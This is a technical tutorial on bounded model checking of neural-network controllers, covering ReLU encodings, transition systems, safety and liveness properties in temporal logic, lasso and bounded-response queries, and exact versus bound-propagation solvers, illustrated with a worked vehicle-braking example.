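# Bounded model checking of learned controllers: safety, liveness and probabilistic properties

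## What is checked when a learned controller is verified?

A learned controller is a trained neural network that repeatedly receives observations of its surroundings and outputs an action. Researchers have built such controllers to set how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, for instance, and to advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another one. Verifying a controller means proving that it meets a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers, or finding one in which it fails. Bounded model checking (BMC) is one way to do this. It uses a solver (a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution) to check whether any behaviour of up to k steps breaks the requirement, where k is a chosen limit.

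Before a solver can check a learned controller, someone has to write the network, its environment and the requirement as formulas. The meaning of the solver's answer depends on how they write them.

### The network

In the standard case the controller is a ReLU network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. The neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. If Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ its table of weights and Bᵢ its list of biases, then

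Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ·Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

except that the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, work a small network through by hand. It has two inputs, both set to 1. The first neuron computes 1 + 2·1 + 1 = 4 and passes on 4. The second computes −5·1 + 1 + 2 = −2 and so passes on 0. A second layer turns these values into 0 and 9, and the output is −18.

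A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative. Once we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which solvers handle quickly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a good solver can ignore many of the combinations.

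The network's weights are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action. Some policies choose at random, with learned probabilities, but below, a policy always gives the same action for the same observation. Verification starts after training, when the weights are fixed. It is needed because a high reward shows only that the controller does well on average, and it may still fail in particular cases. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimising a reward by trial gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

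### The closed loop

A small invented example will serve from here on. A vehicle stands x metres from a wall. At each step its controller reads x and moves the vehicle forward by ½·ReLU(x − 1) metres. That is half the distance to a mark one metre from the wall, and nothing at all once the vehicle has reached the mark. The controller is a ReLU network with a single neuron (weight 1, bias −1, output weight ½). Nobody trained it, but a solver treats it exactly as it would treat a trained one. The vehicle may also drift a further d metres towards the wall, where d lies between 0 and some limit D. The new distance x′ is therefore

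x′ = x − ½·ReLU(x − 1) − d, with 0 ≤ d ≤ D.

The vehicle starts anywhere from 1 to 9 metres away. It is unsafe when x is below 0.5, and its goal is x ≤ 1.1.

If the vehicle starts at 9 metres with no drift (D = 0), the neuron outputs ReLU(8) = 8, so the vehicle moves ½·8 = 4 metres and reaches 5 metres. It then moves ½·4 = 2 metres to reach 3 metres, and ½·2 = 1 metre to reach 2 metres.

The controller read 5 at the second step only because it had moved the vehicle 4 metres at the first. This feedback is the closed loop, and because of it, checking individual decisions is not enough to determine whether a controller is safe. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation, because small errors add up over a long run. Kresse and colleagues describe a car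 approaching an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision. The car has hit nothing yet, but the decision that made the collision unavoidable may have come many steps earlier.

To reason about whole sequences of decisions, verifiers describe controller and environment together as a transition system. Eliyahu and colleagues build theirs from these parts:

- a set of states, where a state records whatever determines what can happen next;
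- a condition I(x) that picks out the initial states;
- a transition relation T(x, x′), which is true when the system can go from state x to state x′ in one step.

A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows permitted steps. In the braking example, the state is the distance x, I(x) is 1 ≤ x ≤ 9, and T(x, x′) is true when some permitted drift d satisfies the equation above. With D = 0, the sequence 9, 5, 3, 2 is the beginning of a run.

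Real controllers have larger states. Aurora, a learned controller for Internet traffic that Eliyahu and colleagues examined, receives a short history of packet delays and losses, so a state is one such history. Its successors are the histories formed by dropping the oldest entry and appending a new measurement. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses a more general set-up, in which the controller may see only part of the environment's state and may carry a memory from step to step. The state then includes that memory.

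When the true transition relation is too complicated to write down, Eliyahu and colleagues use a more permissive T that allows every step that can really happen and perhaps some that cannot. If no run of this permissive system breaks the requirement, no real run does either. But a violating run may contain a step that could never occur, so somebody has to check whether the run is possible.

### What the environment may do

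The formula for the braking example limits the drift but does not otherwise constrain it. The drift may differ from step to step, and it may take its worst value every time. Such an environment is nondeterministic, and a requirement holds in it only if it holds for every drift within those limits. From 9 metres with D = 0.2, for example, the vehicle may next be anywhere between 4.8 and 5 metres, and a proof has to cover that whole interval.

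Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define the systems they verify in the same way. From a state x, the possible next states are

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

one for each disturbance ε in a permitted set. Here u is the neural network, B translates its output into an effect on the state, F describes how the state changes by itself, and δ is the length of a time step. The braking example has this form with F = 0, δ = 1, B·u(x) = −½·ReLU(x − 1) and ε = −d.

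The alternative is an environment in which every possible next state has a probability. Reinforcement learning usually assumes such an environment, although the learner does not fully know the probabilities and has to learn by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process, in which a table gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose the drift equals D on one step in ten, at random, and is 0 otherwise. One can then ask how likely the vehicle is to come within half a metre of the wall, whereas with limits alone one can only ask whether it is possible.

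### The query

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, where Q describes a violation of the requirement. The verifier searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, so the network violates the requirement, and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that there is no such input, so the requirement is proved for every input that meets P, even if there are infinitely many.

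Suppose the small network of Eliyahu and colleagues should give a positive output for all inputs. P then imposes no restriction, and Q is "the output is at most 0". The answer is SAT, and the inputs 1 and 1 are a counterexample because they give an output of −18.

We can check by hand whether the braking controller can ever move the vehicle more than 4 metres in one step, ignoring drift. P is 1 ≤ x ≤ 9, and Q is "the move is greater than 4". Landers and Doryab show how to write a neuron for a solver. With t for the sum and r for the neuron's output, the constraints are (t > 0 ⇒ r = t) and (t ≤ 0 ⇒ r = 0). Here t = x − 1 and the move is ½·r. If the neuron is active, Q requires ½·(x − 1) > 4, so x > 9, which contradicts P. If it is inactive, the move is 0, which does not satisfy Q. The two cases cover every distance between 1 and 9, and neither has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT. If Q is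 changed to "the move is at least 3", the answer becomes SAT, with x = 7 as one counterexample.

Katz and colleagues checked queries of this kind on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They proved, among other things, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This property covers one decision and does not establish where the two aircraft go afterwards. To check a run of k steps, a bounded model checker joins k copies of the network into one larger query.

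Verifiers have become much faster since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu queries took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Its winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,182 as SAT and 1,982 as UNSAT. Most of those queries concern classifiers of images or text, so the results are weak evidence of how controllers fare over many steps.

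A third outcome is that the tool runs out of time or reports "unknown", which is not evidence of a fault. Many tools use rough bounds to run faster, and Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller which such a method fails to certify may still be safe.

An UNSAT answer also requires more trust in the tool than a SAT answer. Anybody can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, as the competition's organisers did, but an UNSAT answer usually comes with no comparable check. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that one longer-term goal is proofs that a second program can check.

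### Why testing is not enough

Testing means running the controller from a number of starting points and watching what happens. It can reveal a fault but cannot show that there is none, because the controller may fail from a starting point that was not tried. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent to a target past obstacles, and picked the five best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but the verifier returned SAT for all five, meaning that each had inputs for which its decision led into a wall.

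These queries range over all inputs, including some that the agent might never meet on a run from a normal start. But the five policies also collided in a further evaluation, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%, so their unsafe behaviour is not limited to such inputs. Collisions that rare are easy to miss in testing. If a policy collides in 0.33% of trials, 100 trials will pass without a collision about 72% of the time.

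### Always, eventually, until

Requirements on runs need a way to talk about time, and most work in this field takes it from linear temporal logic. Hosseini and colleagues use these operators, among others:

| Symbol | Reading | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | φ always holds | □(x ≥ 0.5): the vehicle never becomes unsafe |
| ◇φ | φ holds eventually, now or at some later step | ◇(x ≤ 1.1): the vehicle reaches its goal |
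| ψ U φ | ψ holds until φ does, and φ does come to hold | (x ≥ 0.5) U (x ≤ 1.1): the vehicle reaches its goal and is safe until then |

The "until" requirement applies only until the vehicle reaches the goal. A vehicle that stopped at 1.1 metres and later drifted into the wall would satisfy it but break the "always" requirement.

A system satisfies a formula when every run from every initial state does, so one bad run refutes it. "Always" formulas like the one in the table are safety properties, and "eventually" formulas like the one below it are liveness properties. Robots need both kinds. The case study *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) used verification to filter out policies that could collide or loop endlessly without arriving.

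The operators also have versions with a deadline. For example, ◇≤k φ means that φ holds within k steps. In the run that began 9, 5, 3, 2, the vehicle is still 2 metres from the wall after three steps. The run has therefore violated ◇≤3(x ≤ 1.1), whatever happens later, but it has not violated ◇(x ≤ 1.1), because the vehicle may still come within 1.1 metres of the wall at a later step.

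## What makes a requirement a safety property or a liveness property?

A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite initial part after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Reaching a goal by a deadline is an example, because a missed deadline can't be made up later. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite initial part of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it, as when a vehicle must reach its goal but has no deadline. Many requirements are neither, but each can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

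### Where the terms come from

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms safety and liveness for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Robert Floyd had earlier shown how to prove partial correctness and termination for ordinary programs, which start, compute and stop. Partial correctness means that if the program stops, its result is right, and termination means that it does stop. But few multiprocess algorithms are meant to stop, as Lamport (2024) recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, so he generalized partial correctness to safety and termination to liveness. He took the names from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they mean something slightly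 different.

These informal descriptions depend on wording, because the same requirement can be stated as something that must happen ("The vehicle must stop within three seconds") or as something that will not happen ("The vehicle will not still be moving after three seconds"). Lamport made the idea of safety precise in 1984. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness and gave a slightly different definition of safety, which is used below.

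### The definitions

Alpern and Schneider treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is the set of such sequences that satisfy the requirement. Below, σᵢ denotes the first i states of an infinite sequence σ, and αβ denotes a finite sequence α followed by an infinite sequence β.

P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P:

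if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies P:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

In the braking example, □(x ≥ 0.5) is a safety property. A sequence that violates it contains a distance below 0.5, and so does every continuation from that point. ◇(x ≤ 1.1) is a liveness property, because any finite list of distances can continue with 1, 1, 1 and so on, which satisfies it. ◇≤3(x ≤ 1.1) is a safety property, because a sequence violates it when its first four distances are all above 1.1, and later distances cannot undo the violation.

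These definitions include sequences that the system under test cannot produce. For example, the list 2, 2, 2 counts as repairable because it can continue as the sequence of distances 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, …, even if no controller would produce that sequence. The classification therefore depends only on the requirement, so one can work it out before looking at the network.

Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain the distinction with an imaginary monitor that watches an infinite run one observation at a time and keeps a list of the verdicts still possible. If a run violates a safety property, "satisfied" drops off the list after finitely many observations. For a liveness property, "satisfied" stays on the list forever, even if the run violates the property.

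Alpern and Schneider classify several standard requirements on programs:

| Requirement | Kind | What it forbids or demands |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Safety | Forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at once |
| Deadlock freedom | Safety | Forbids deadlock |
| First come, first served | Safety | Forbids serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting |
| Termination | Liveness | Demands that the program complete its last instruction |
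| Guaranteed service | Liveness | Demands that every request eventually receive service |
| Starvation freedom | Liveness | Demands that a process make progress infinitely often |

"First come, first served" is a safety property because it only restricts the order of service, so a system that never serves anybody satisfies it. The bad thing that a safety property forbids always happens at an identifiable point, but the good thing that a liveness property requires may be an endless series of events, as in starvation freedom.

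The set of all sequences is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. If a safety property excludes even one sequence, some finite prefix of that sequence cannot be extended to satisfy the property, so the property cannot be a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider argue that the definition of liveness could not be looser. If a requirement fails the definition, some finite sequence has no acceptable continuation. That sequence is a bad thing that the requirement forbids, so the requirement is at least partly about safety. Stricter definitions are possible, but they leave out ordinary cases. A. P. Sistla proposed one under which any sequence that satisfies the requirement must still satisfy it after any finite beginning is added. Guaranteed service fails this test because a sequence with no requests satisfies it trivially, but if a single request is added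 at the start, that request is never answered. Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove a formal definition of liveness correct, because "good thing" has no exact meaning to compare it with.

Both definitions apply to one run at a time. A requirement such as "at most one run in a hundred comes within half a metre of the wall" concerns the distribution over runs, so it is not a set of sequences and falls outside this classification.

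### What a finite run can refute

If a system violates a safety property, some finite run demonstrates the violation. A bounded model checker will therefore find it once the bound k is large enough, given enough time.

A finite list of states cannot refute a liveness property by itself. Suppose a faulty braking controller stops moving the vehicle once it is within 2 metres of the wall, and there is no drift. A vehicle that starts at 2 metres stays there and never reaches its goal. Observing the distances 2, 2, 2 does not prove this, since the next distance could be 1. The transition relation proves it, because the only step it allows from 2 metres is back to 2 metres. Bounded checkers use the transition relation to search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat for ever, although some liveness violations never repeat a state.

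Safety and liveness properties also require different kinds of proof. Lamport already treated them in separate sections because the techniques were so different. A safety proof typically uses an inductive invariant, a set of good states that contains the initial states and that no step leaves. For liveness, the usual tool is a ranking function, which measures the remaining distance to the goal and can decrease only finitely many times. Boker and colleagues describe invariants as a simpler technique than ranking functions.

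Liveness proofs are also more sensitive to what the model allows the environment to do. In Lamport's main example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The model permits executions in which only the producer ever gets a turn. These don't affect a safety proof, because any finite part of one could also begin an execution in which the consumer gets its turn later. But a proof that the consumer makes progress must first rule them out. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly restrict the environment when they require that Aurora, the controller for Internet traffic, always eventually raise its sending rate if excellent network conditions persist. Without that condition, Aurora would have good reason to violate the requirement on a network that stayed congested forever.

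### Every requirement splits in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a run meets the requirement exactly when it satisfies both.

The safety part is the closure of P, written P̄. It consists of the sequences whose finite beginnings can all be continued to satisfy P. If a sequence lies outside P̄, one of its finite beginnings cannot be continued to satisfy P, so every sequence with that beginning also lies outside P̄. P̄ is therefore a safety property, and it is the smallest one that contains P.

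The liveness part, L, contains every sequence in P and every sequence outside P̄. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation of α lies outside P̄ and is therefore in L.

L contains only the sequences in P and those outside P̄, so any sequence in both P̄ and L must be in P. Conversely, every sequence in P is in both P̄ and L. Hence P = P̄ ∩ L. The original proof uses a topology in which two sequences are close when they share a long initial segment. Safety properties are then the closed sets and liveness properties the dense sets.

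"a until b", written a U b, is a good example because it is neither safety nor liveness. Its safety part is "a unless b", written a W b, which differs only in that b may never come, provided that a then holds for ever. Its liveness part can be "eventually b":

a U b = (a W b) ∧ ◇b.

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small hardware counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one at each clock tick. a is true while the counter is below 60, and b is true when it equals 60. From 61 to 63 neither is true. The safety part forbids any state in which neither is true before b has occurred. The liveness part requires the counter to reach 60. The proof uses an invariant that excludes the forbidden states for the safety part, and a rank that starts at 61 and falls by one at each tick for the liveness part.

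The split is not unique. The construction in the theorem gives a larger liveness part than ◇b, because it also admits sequences that violate a W b and never reach b. Its intersection with a W b is still the same, since a W b excludes those sequences.

Splitting a requirement can also expose a mistake in it. The braking requirement (x ≥ 0.5) U (x ≤ 1.1) appears to demand safe arrival, but its safety part forbids nothing, because the vehicle cannot be below 0.5 metres and above 1.1 metres at the same time. A vehicle that jumps from 2 metres to 0.3 metres satisfies the whole formula, since 0.3 is below 1.1 and counts as the goal. If the goal is 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 instead, the safety part rules out every sequence that begins 2, 0.3.

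Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. This includes safety properties such as □(x ≥ 0.5). Several liveness requirements can therefore form a safety property together, so one has to classify the whole list of requirements as well as each item.

### Deadlines

"Stop within three seconds" is a safety property, even though it requires progress. If the controller acts ten times a second and the vehicle is still moving after 30 steps, no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Such requirements are called bounded response. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) contrasts them with ordinary response, in which the good event may come at any time, and writes that bounded response "has many characteristics of safety".

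The wording is cautious because the classification can depend on how a model treats time. If a model's steps last one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches two seconds. The vehicle can then keep moving for infinitely many steps without any finite stretch showing a missed deadline. Henzinger handles this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as that time advances without bound. In a controller whose steps all have the same length, this condition always holds, so bounded response is a safety property.

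*From Liveness to Promptness* observes that designers tend to read ◇φ as "φ within k steps" for some unknown k, although the operator sets no limit on the wait. If someone can name an acceptable k, it is usually worth specifying. With no drift, the braking controller halves its distance to the 1-metre mark at each step, so from 9 metres it reaches 1 + 8/2⁷ = 1.0625 metres after seven steps. It therefore satisfies ◇≤7(x ≤ 1.1) and violates ◇≤6(x ≤ 1.1). A seven-step search is enough to check both properties, but no fixed number of steps is enough to decide ◇(x ≤ 1.1) for every possible controller.

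Eliyahu and colleagues call such a requirement "bounded liveness". Their solver searches for a violating run x₁, …, xₖ that starts in an initial state and has no good state from xₗ to xₖ. With l = 1 and k = 4, the braking run 9, 5, 3, 2 is a violation. They say the requirement is not liveness, because the violating run is finite, and not safety as they define it, because a single bad state is enough to violate safety under their definition. Under the general definition it is safety, because no continuation of a finite run that has missed its deadline can satisfy the requirement.

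The mismatch arises because their narrower definition applies to one state at a time. It disappears if the state also includes a step counter and a flag that shows whether a good state has occurred since step l. A violation is then a single bad state, in which the counter equals k and the flag is unset. More generally, Lamport notes that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, a condition on single states.

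### Runs that have to end

Pensieve is a learned controller that chooses the resolution of each chunk of a video as it downloads. One natural requirement is that it should eventually stop choosing the lowest resolution if the connection is excellent. This resembles a liveness property, but Pensieve's state includes the number of chunks left, which falls by one at every step, so no state can recur and a search for a lasso would find nothing. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore classed this requirement, and a companion for poor connections, as bounded liveness. Amir and colleagues later classed both as safety properties because every download ends.

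The later label, safety, is right for a video of known length, because "raise the resolution before the download ends" then means "raise it within n steps". If the length is left open, the label also depends on the fact that Pensieve's downloads end. An infinite sequence in which the number of remaining chunks never falls and the resolution never rises violates the requirement, but no finite part of it does. Pensieve cannot produce such a sequence, so the requirement is a safety property if we consider only runs that end, much as a deadline is a safety property if we assume that time advances.

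### Service without a deadline

"Every job is eventually served" is a liveness property because, however long the queue has grown, the run can still continue with no new arrivals until the system has served every waiting job. "No job waits more than 20 steps" is a safety property. Proving the liveness property does not rule out a wait of a million steps.

Published requirements are often not open-ended. Eliyahu and colleagues state four requirements for DeepRM, a learned scheduler for computing clusters, and each concerns a single decision, such as not waiting when all resources are free and one large job is in the queue. All four are safety properties, and together they do not imply that every job gets served.

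Authors also mean different things by "eventually". In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) require every infinite run to contain at least one good state. Amir and colleagues (2021) require every infinite run to contain infinitely many. If Aurora raised its rate once and never again, it would pass by the 2024 definition and fail by the 2021 one. Both are liveness properties in the general sense, but proving the 2024 property does not prove the 2021 one.

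### Reaching a goal without a collision

Mandal and colleagues study a reach-while-avoid task for a spacecraft with a learned controller. The spacecraft must eventually reach its destination and must never enter an unsafe state, for instance by breaking a velocity limit.

This requirement is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because nothing that happens afterwards can undo a collision. It is not a safety property because a spacecraft that circles forever without arriving violates it, even though at every moment the spacecraft could still arrive. A proof has to show both that the spacecraft never collides and that it eventually arrives. Mandal and colleagues also stipulate that no state may be both a goal and unsafe, which rules out the mistake in the braking formula above.

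### A safety property labelled as liveness

*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) describes a liveness property as one that requires the system to keep changing. Its examples include a robot whose speed should always stay above a given value v and a laser sensor that should always rotate. The speed requirement is clearly meant to make the robot get somewhere, but it is a safety property by the formal definition, because a single moment at or below v violates it and nothing later can undo the violation.

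Calling this requirement a liveness property may lead a reader to infer that the system eventually reaches its goal, but a robot that drives in circles at full speed satisfies the requirement and never gets there. The label could also lead someone verifying the system to look for a ranking function when an invariant would be enough. The paper uses the requirement only as a training reward, which gives the network credit for each quantity above its threshold. The method's verified guarantees concern a separate requirement, that the system stay out of an unsafe region.

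## How does bounded model checking search for a violation?

A bounded model checker describes a violating run of a chosen length in a single formula, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds such values, they give the violating run state by state. If it proves that none exist, no run of that length violates the requirement, and the checker can try a longer run.

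### Where the method comes from

Engineers first used this method on computer chips. In the 1990s, the leading checkers for chip designs computed every state a circuit could reach. They started with the initial states and repeatedly added the states reachable in one more step, until they found a bad state or had no new states to add. To save memory, they stored these sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent Boolean functions. BDDs could handle more than 10²⁰ states, but for some circuits they grew too large for the computers of the time.

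Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, instead used a SAT solver, which works on Boolean formulas, whose variables can only be true or false. Their formula is satisfiable exactly when the circuit has a counterexample of length k, so there is no need to compute the set of reachable states. In one test, on a faulty version of a circuit that shares a resource among 15 users, the better of two BDD-based checkers took 1,429 seconds to find a counterexample, while each of the two SAT solvers took at most one second.

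A later survey, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues' *Bounded Model Checking* (2003), illustrates the formula with two programs that must never use a shared resource at the same time. Each state has one bit per program, which is 1 while that program is using the resource. The initial state is 00, and a deliberate fault permits a step from 10 to 11. For a run of two steps, the formula requires that the first state be 00, both steps be permitted, and at least one of the three states be 11. The solver finds the violating run 00, 10, 11. The survey adds that some problems are still easier to solve with BDDs, and that SAT solving usually did better only up to about 60 to 80 steps.

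A circuit's state is a list of bits, but a learned controller's state usually contains real numbers, such as a distance. The formulas keep the same structure, but the solver has to handle arithmetic as well as Boolean logic.

### The three queries

Eliyahu and colleagues use one query for safety, one for liveness and one for bounded response. Each is a search for states x₁, …, xₖ, and all three begin with the condition that these states form a run:

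Run = I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ).

Here ∧ means "and". The first state must be an initial state, and the system must permit each of the k − 1 transitions. In the rest of the formulas, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", B(x) means that x is a bad state, and G(x) means that x is a good one.

| Query | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety | Run ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)) |
| Lasso | Run ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁) |
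| Bounded response | Run ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) |

In these formulas k is the number of states, but in the 1999 formulas it is the number of transitions. Below, a step is always one transition, so a search six steps deep covers seven states, which is k = 7 in the table.

The safety query is satisfiable if some run of k states contains a bad state. Checkers usually start with a small k and raise it as time permits. If they raise it by one each time, the first violation they find is as short as possible, which makes it easier to understand. The formula relies on every state having a successor. If a model stops at a collision, a run that collides after two steps cannot continue to ten states, so a query with k = 10 misses it. The checker then finds the collision only if it also tries smaller values of k.

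The lasso query is satisfiable if a run returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one. Biere and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts. By mistake, each shift inserts a 1 instead of a 0. The solver finds the state 111, which leads back to itself, so the register can stay full forever.

The repeated state must belong to a single run. Hosseini and colleagues publish a lasso procedure that compares the states reachable at one time with those reachable at another, and reports a lasso if the two sets overlap. Taken literally, this procedure can raise a false alarm. In the braking example without drift, one vehicle may start 3 metres from the wall, and another may start at 5 metres and reach 3 metres after one step. The sets overlap, but neither vehicle ever returns to a distance it has left, and both reach the goal. The formula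 in the table avoids this because x₁, …, xₖ all come from the same run.

The bounded-response query is satisfiable if some run has no good state from xₗ to xₖ. The previous section showed that, without drift, the braking controller always reaches its goal within seven steps but not always within six. With l = 1, the answer is therefore SAT for a six-step deadline (k = 7) and UNSAT for a seven-step deadline (k = 8). The UNSAT answer proves that this requirement holds, because states after the deadline don't affect it. For the other two queries, UNSAT rules out only violations of the length searched.

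### Putting the network into the formula

The network is part of the transition relation T, because the next state depends on the controller's action. A run of several steps uses the network repeatedly on different inputs, so the formula needs a separate copy for each use. The copies share weights but have their own variables, since a neuron may be active at one step and inactive at the next.

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool, whiRL, that combines k copies of the network into one large network. It passes this network to an ordinary verifier with an input condition P and an output condition Q. P requires that the first copy receives an initial state and that each later copy receives a possible successor of the state before it. Q requires that at least one state is bad or, for the other two queries, that the relevant states are not good. In their worked example, the network has two inputs,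 and its output affects their next values. If the output is positive, the inputs may rise by up to ½, and otherwise they may fall by up to ½. Three copies make a network with six inputs and three outputs, and P links each later copy's inputs to the previous copy's output.

The last copy is needed only if the requirement involves the controller's final action. In the braking example, the requirement involves only distances, so a run of six steps needs six copies.

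If the environment is simple, it can become part of the network too. Without drift, the vehicle's next distance is x − ½·ReLU(x − 1). The layer that computes this ReLU must also pass on x. An extra neuron does this by computing ReLU(x), which equals x because x is never negative here. *BernBRS* (2026) uses such copy neurons to merge several steps of a controller and its environment into a single network that maps the first state to the last. The merger is exact, but the resulting guarantee covers only the environment as modelled.

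Some controllers are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) proved that a recurrent network gives the same output on a sequence of n inputs as a suitable feed-forward network, whose layers pass the memory forward along with the remaining inputs. The feed-forward network grows quickly with n, so Hosseini and colleagues instead write the constraints for each step directly in terms of the step before.

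That leaves the ReLUs. One option is the case split from the first section, in which a neuron is either active or inactive. The other is a mixed-integer constraint, which replaces the two cases with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. In the braking example the neuron's sum t is x − 1, which never exceeds 8, and four inequalities on its output r are enough:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x − 1, r ≤ 8δ, r ≤ x − 1 + 8(1 − δ).

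If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force r = x − 1. If δ = 0, the first and third force r = 0. The number 8 only has to be large enough that each inequality has no effect when it isn't needed.

### Exact search

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle the case splits by combining a SAT solver with a procedure for arithmetic. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on every neuron and solving the linear problem that remains in each combination of cases is practical only for very small networks. Their solver, Reluplex, puts off the splits. It works with provisional values that may break some of the ReLU constraints, such as t = 3 with r = 0, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron's values more than a set number of times. In their experiments, many neurons never needed a split.

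A mixed-integer solver typically begins by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. If this easier problem has no solution, the original has none either. If it has a solution in which some δ is a fraction, such as 0.4, the solver tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately.

Both approaches are exact. Given enough time, they either produce a violating run or prove that there is none of that length.

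### Bound propagation

A much faster method computes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer and step by step. The true values always lie within the bounds, so if the bounds satisfy the requirement, every run does. But the bounds may also include values that no run can produce, so if the bounds overlap the bad states, the method can only return "unknown".

Hosseini and colleagues show how this happens with a small recurrent network. At each step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes

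y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + previous z),

where z starts at 0. The requirement is that z stay at or below 2. The bounds for y₁ are 0 and 1, and those for y₂ are 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ appears to reach 1. The upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 at every step. It is 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 3 after the third, when the method can no longer prove the requirement.

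The exact value of z is always 0, because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. The difference is −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁ and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Bound propagation missed this because it combined the largest y₁, which requires x₂ = 1, with the smallest y₂, which requires x₂ = 0.

The braking example has the same problem after a single step. Suppose the drift is at most D = 0.1, and the vehicle starts between 1 and 9 metres from the wall and moves between 0 and 4 metres. If we treat these ranges as independent, the next distance appears to lie between 1 − 4 − 0.1 = −3.1 and 9 metres, so a crash seems possible. But only a vehicle that starts at 9 metres moves 4 metres, and the true range is 0.9 to 5 metres.

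Rough bounds can still make an exact search easier. At the first braking step, x − 1 lies between 0 and 8, so we can replace ReLU(x − 1) with x − 1. The next distance is then ½x + ½ − d, which gives the correct range directly. Hosseini and colleagues use bounds this way to simplify as many neurons as possible before they call a mixed-integer solver.

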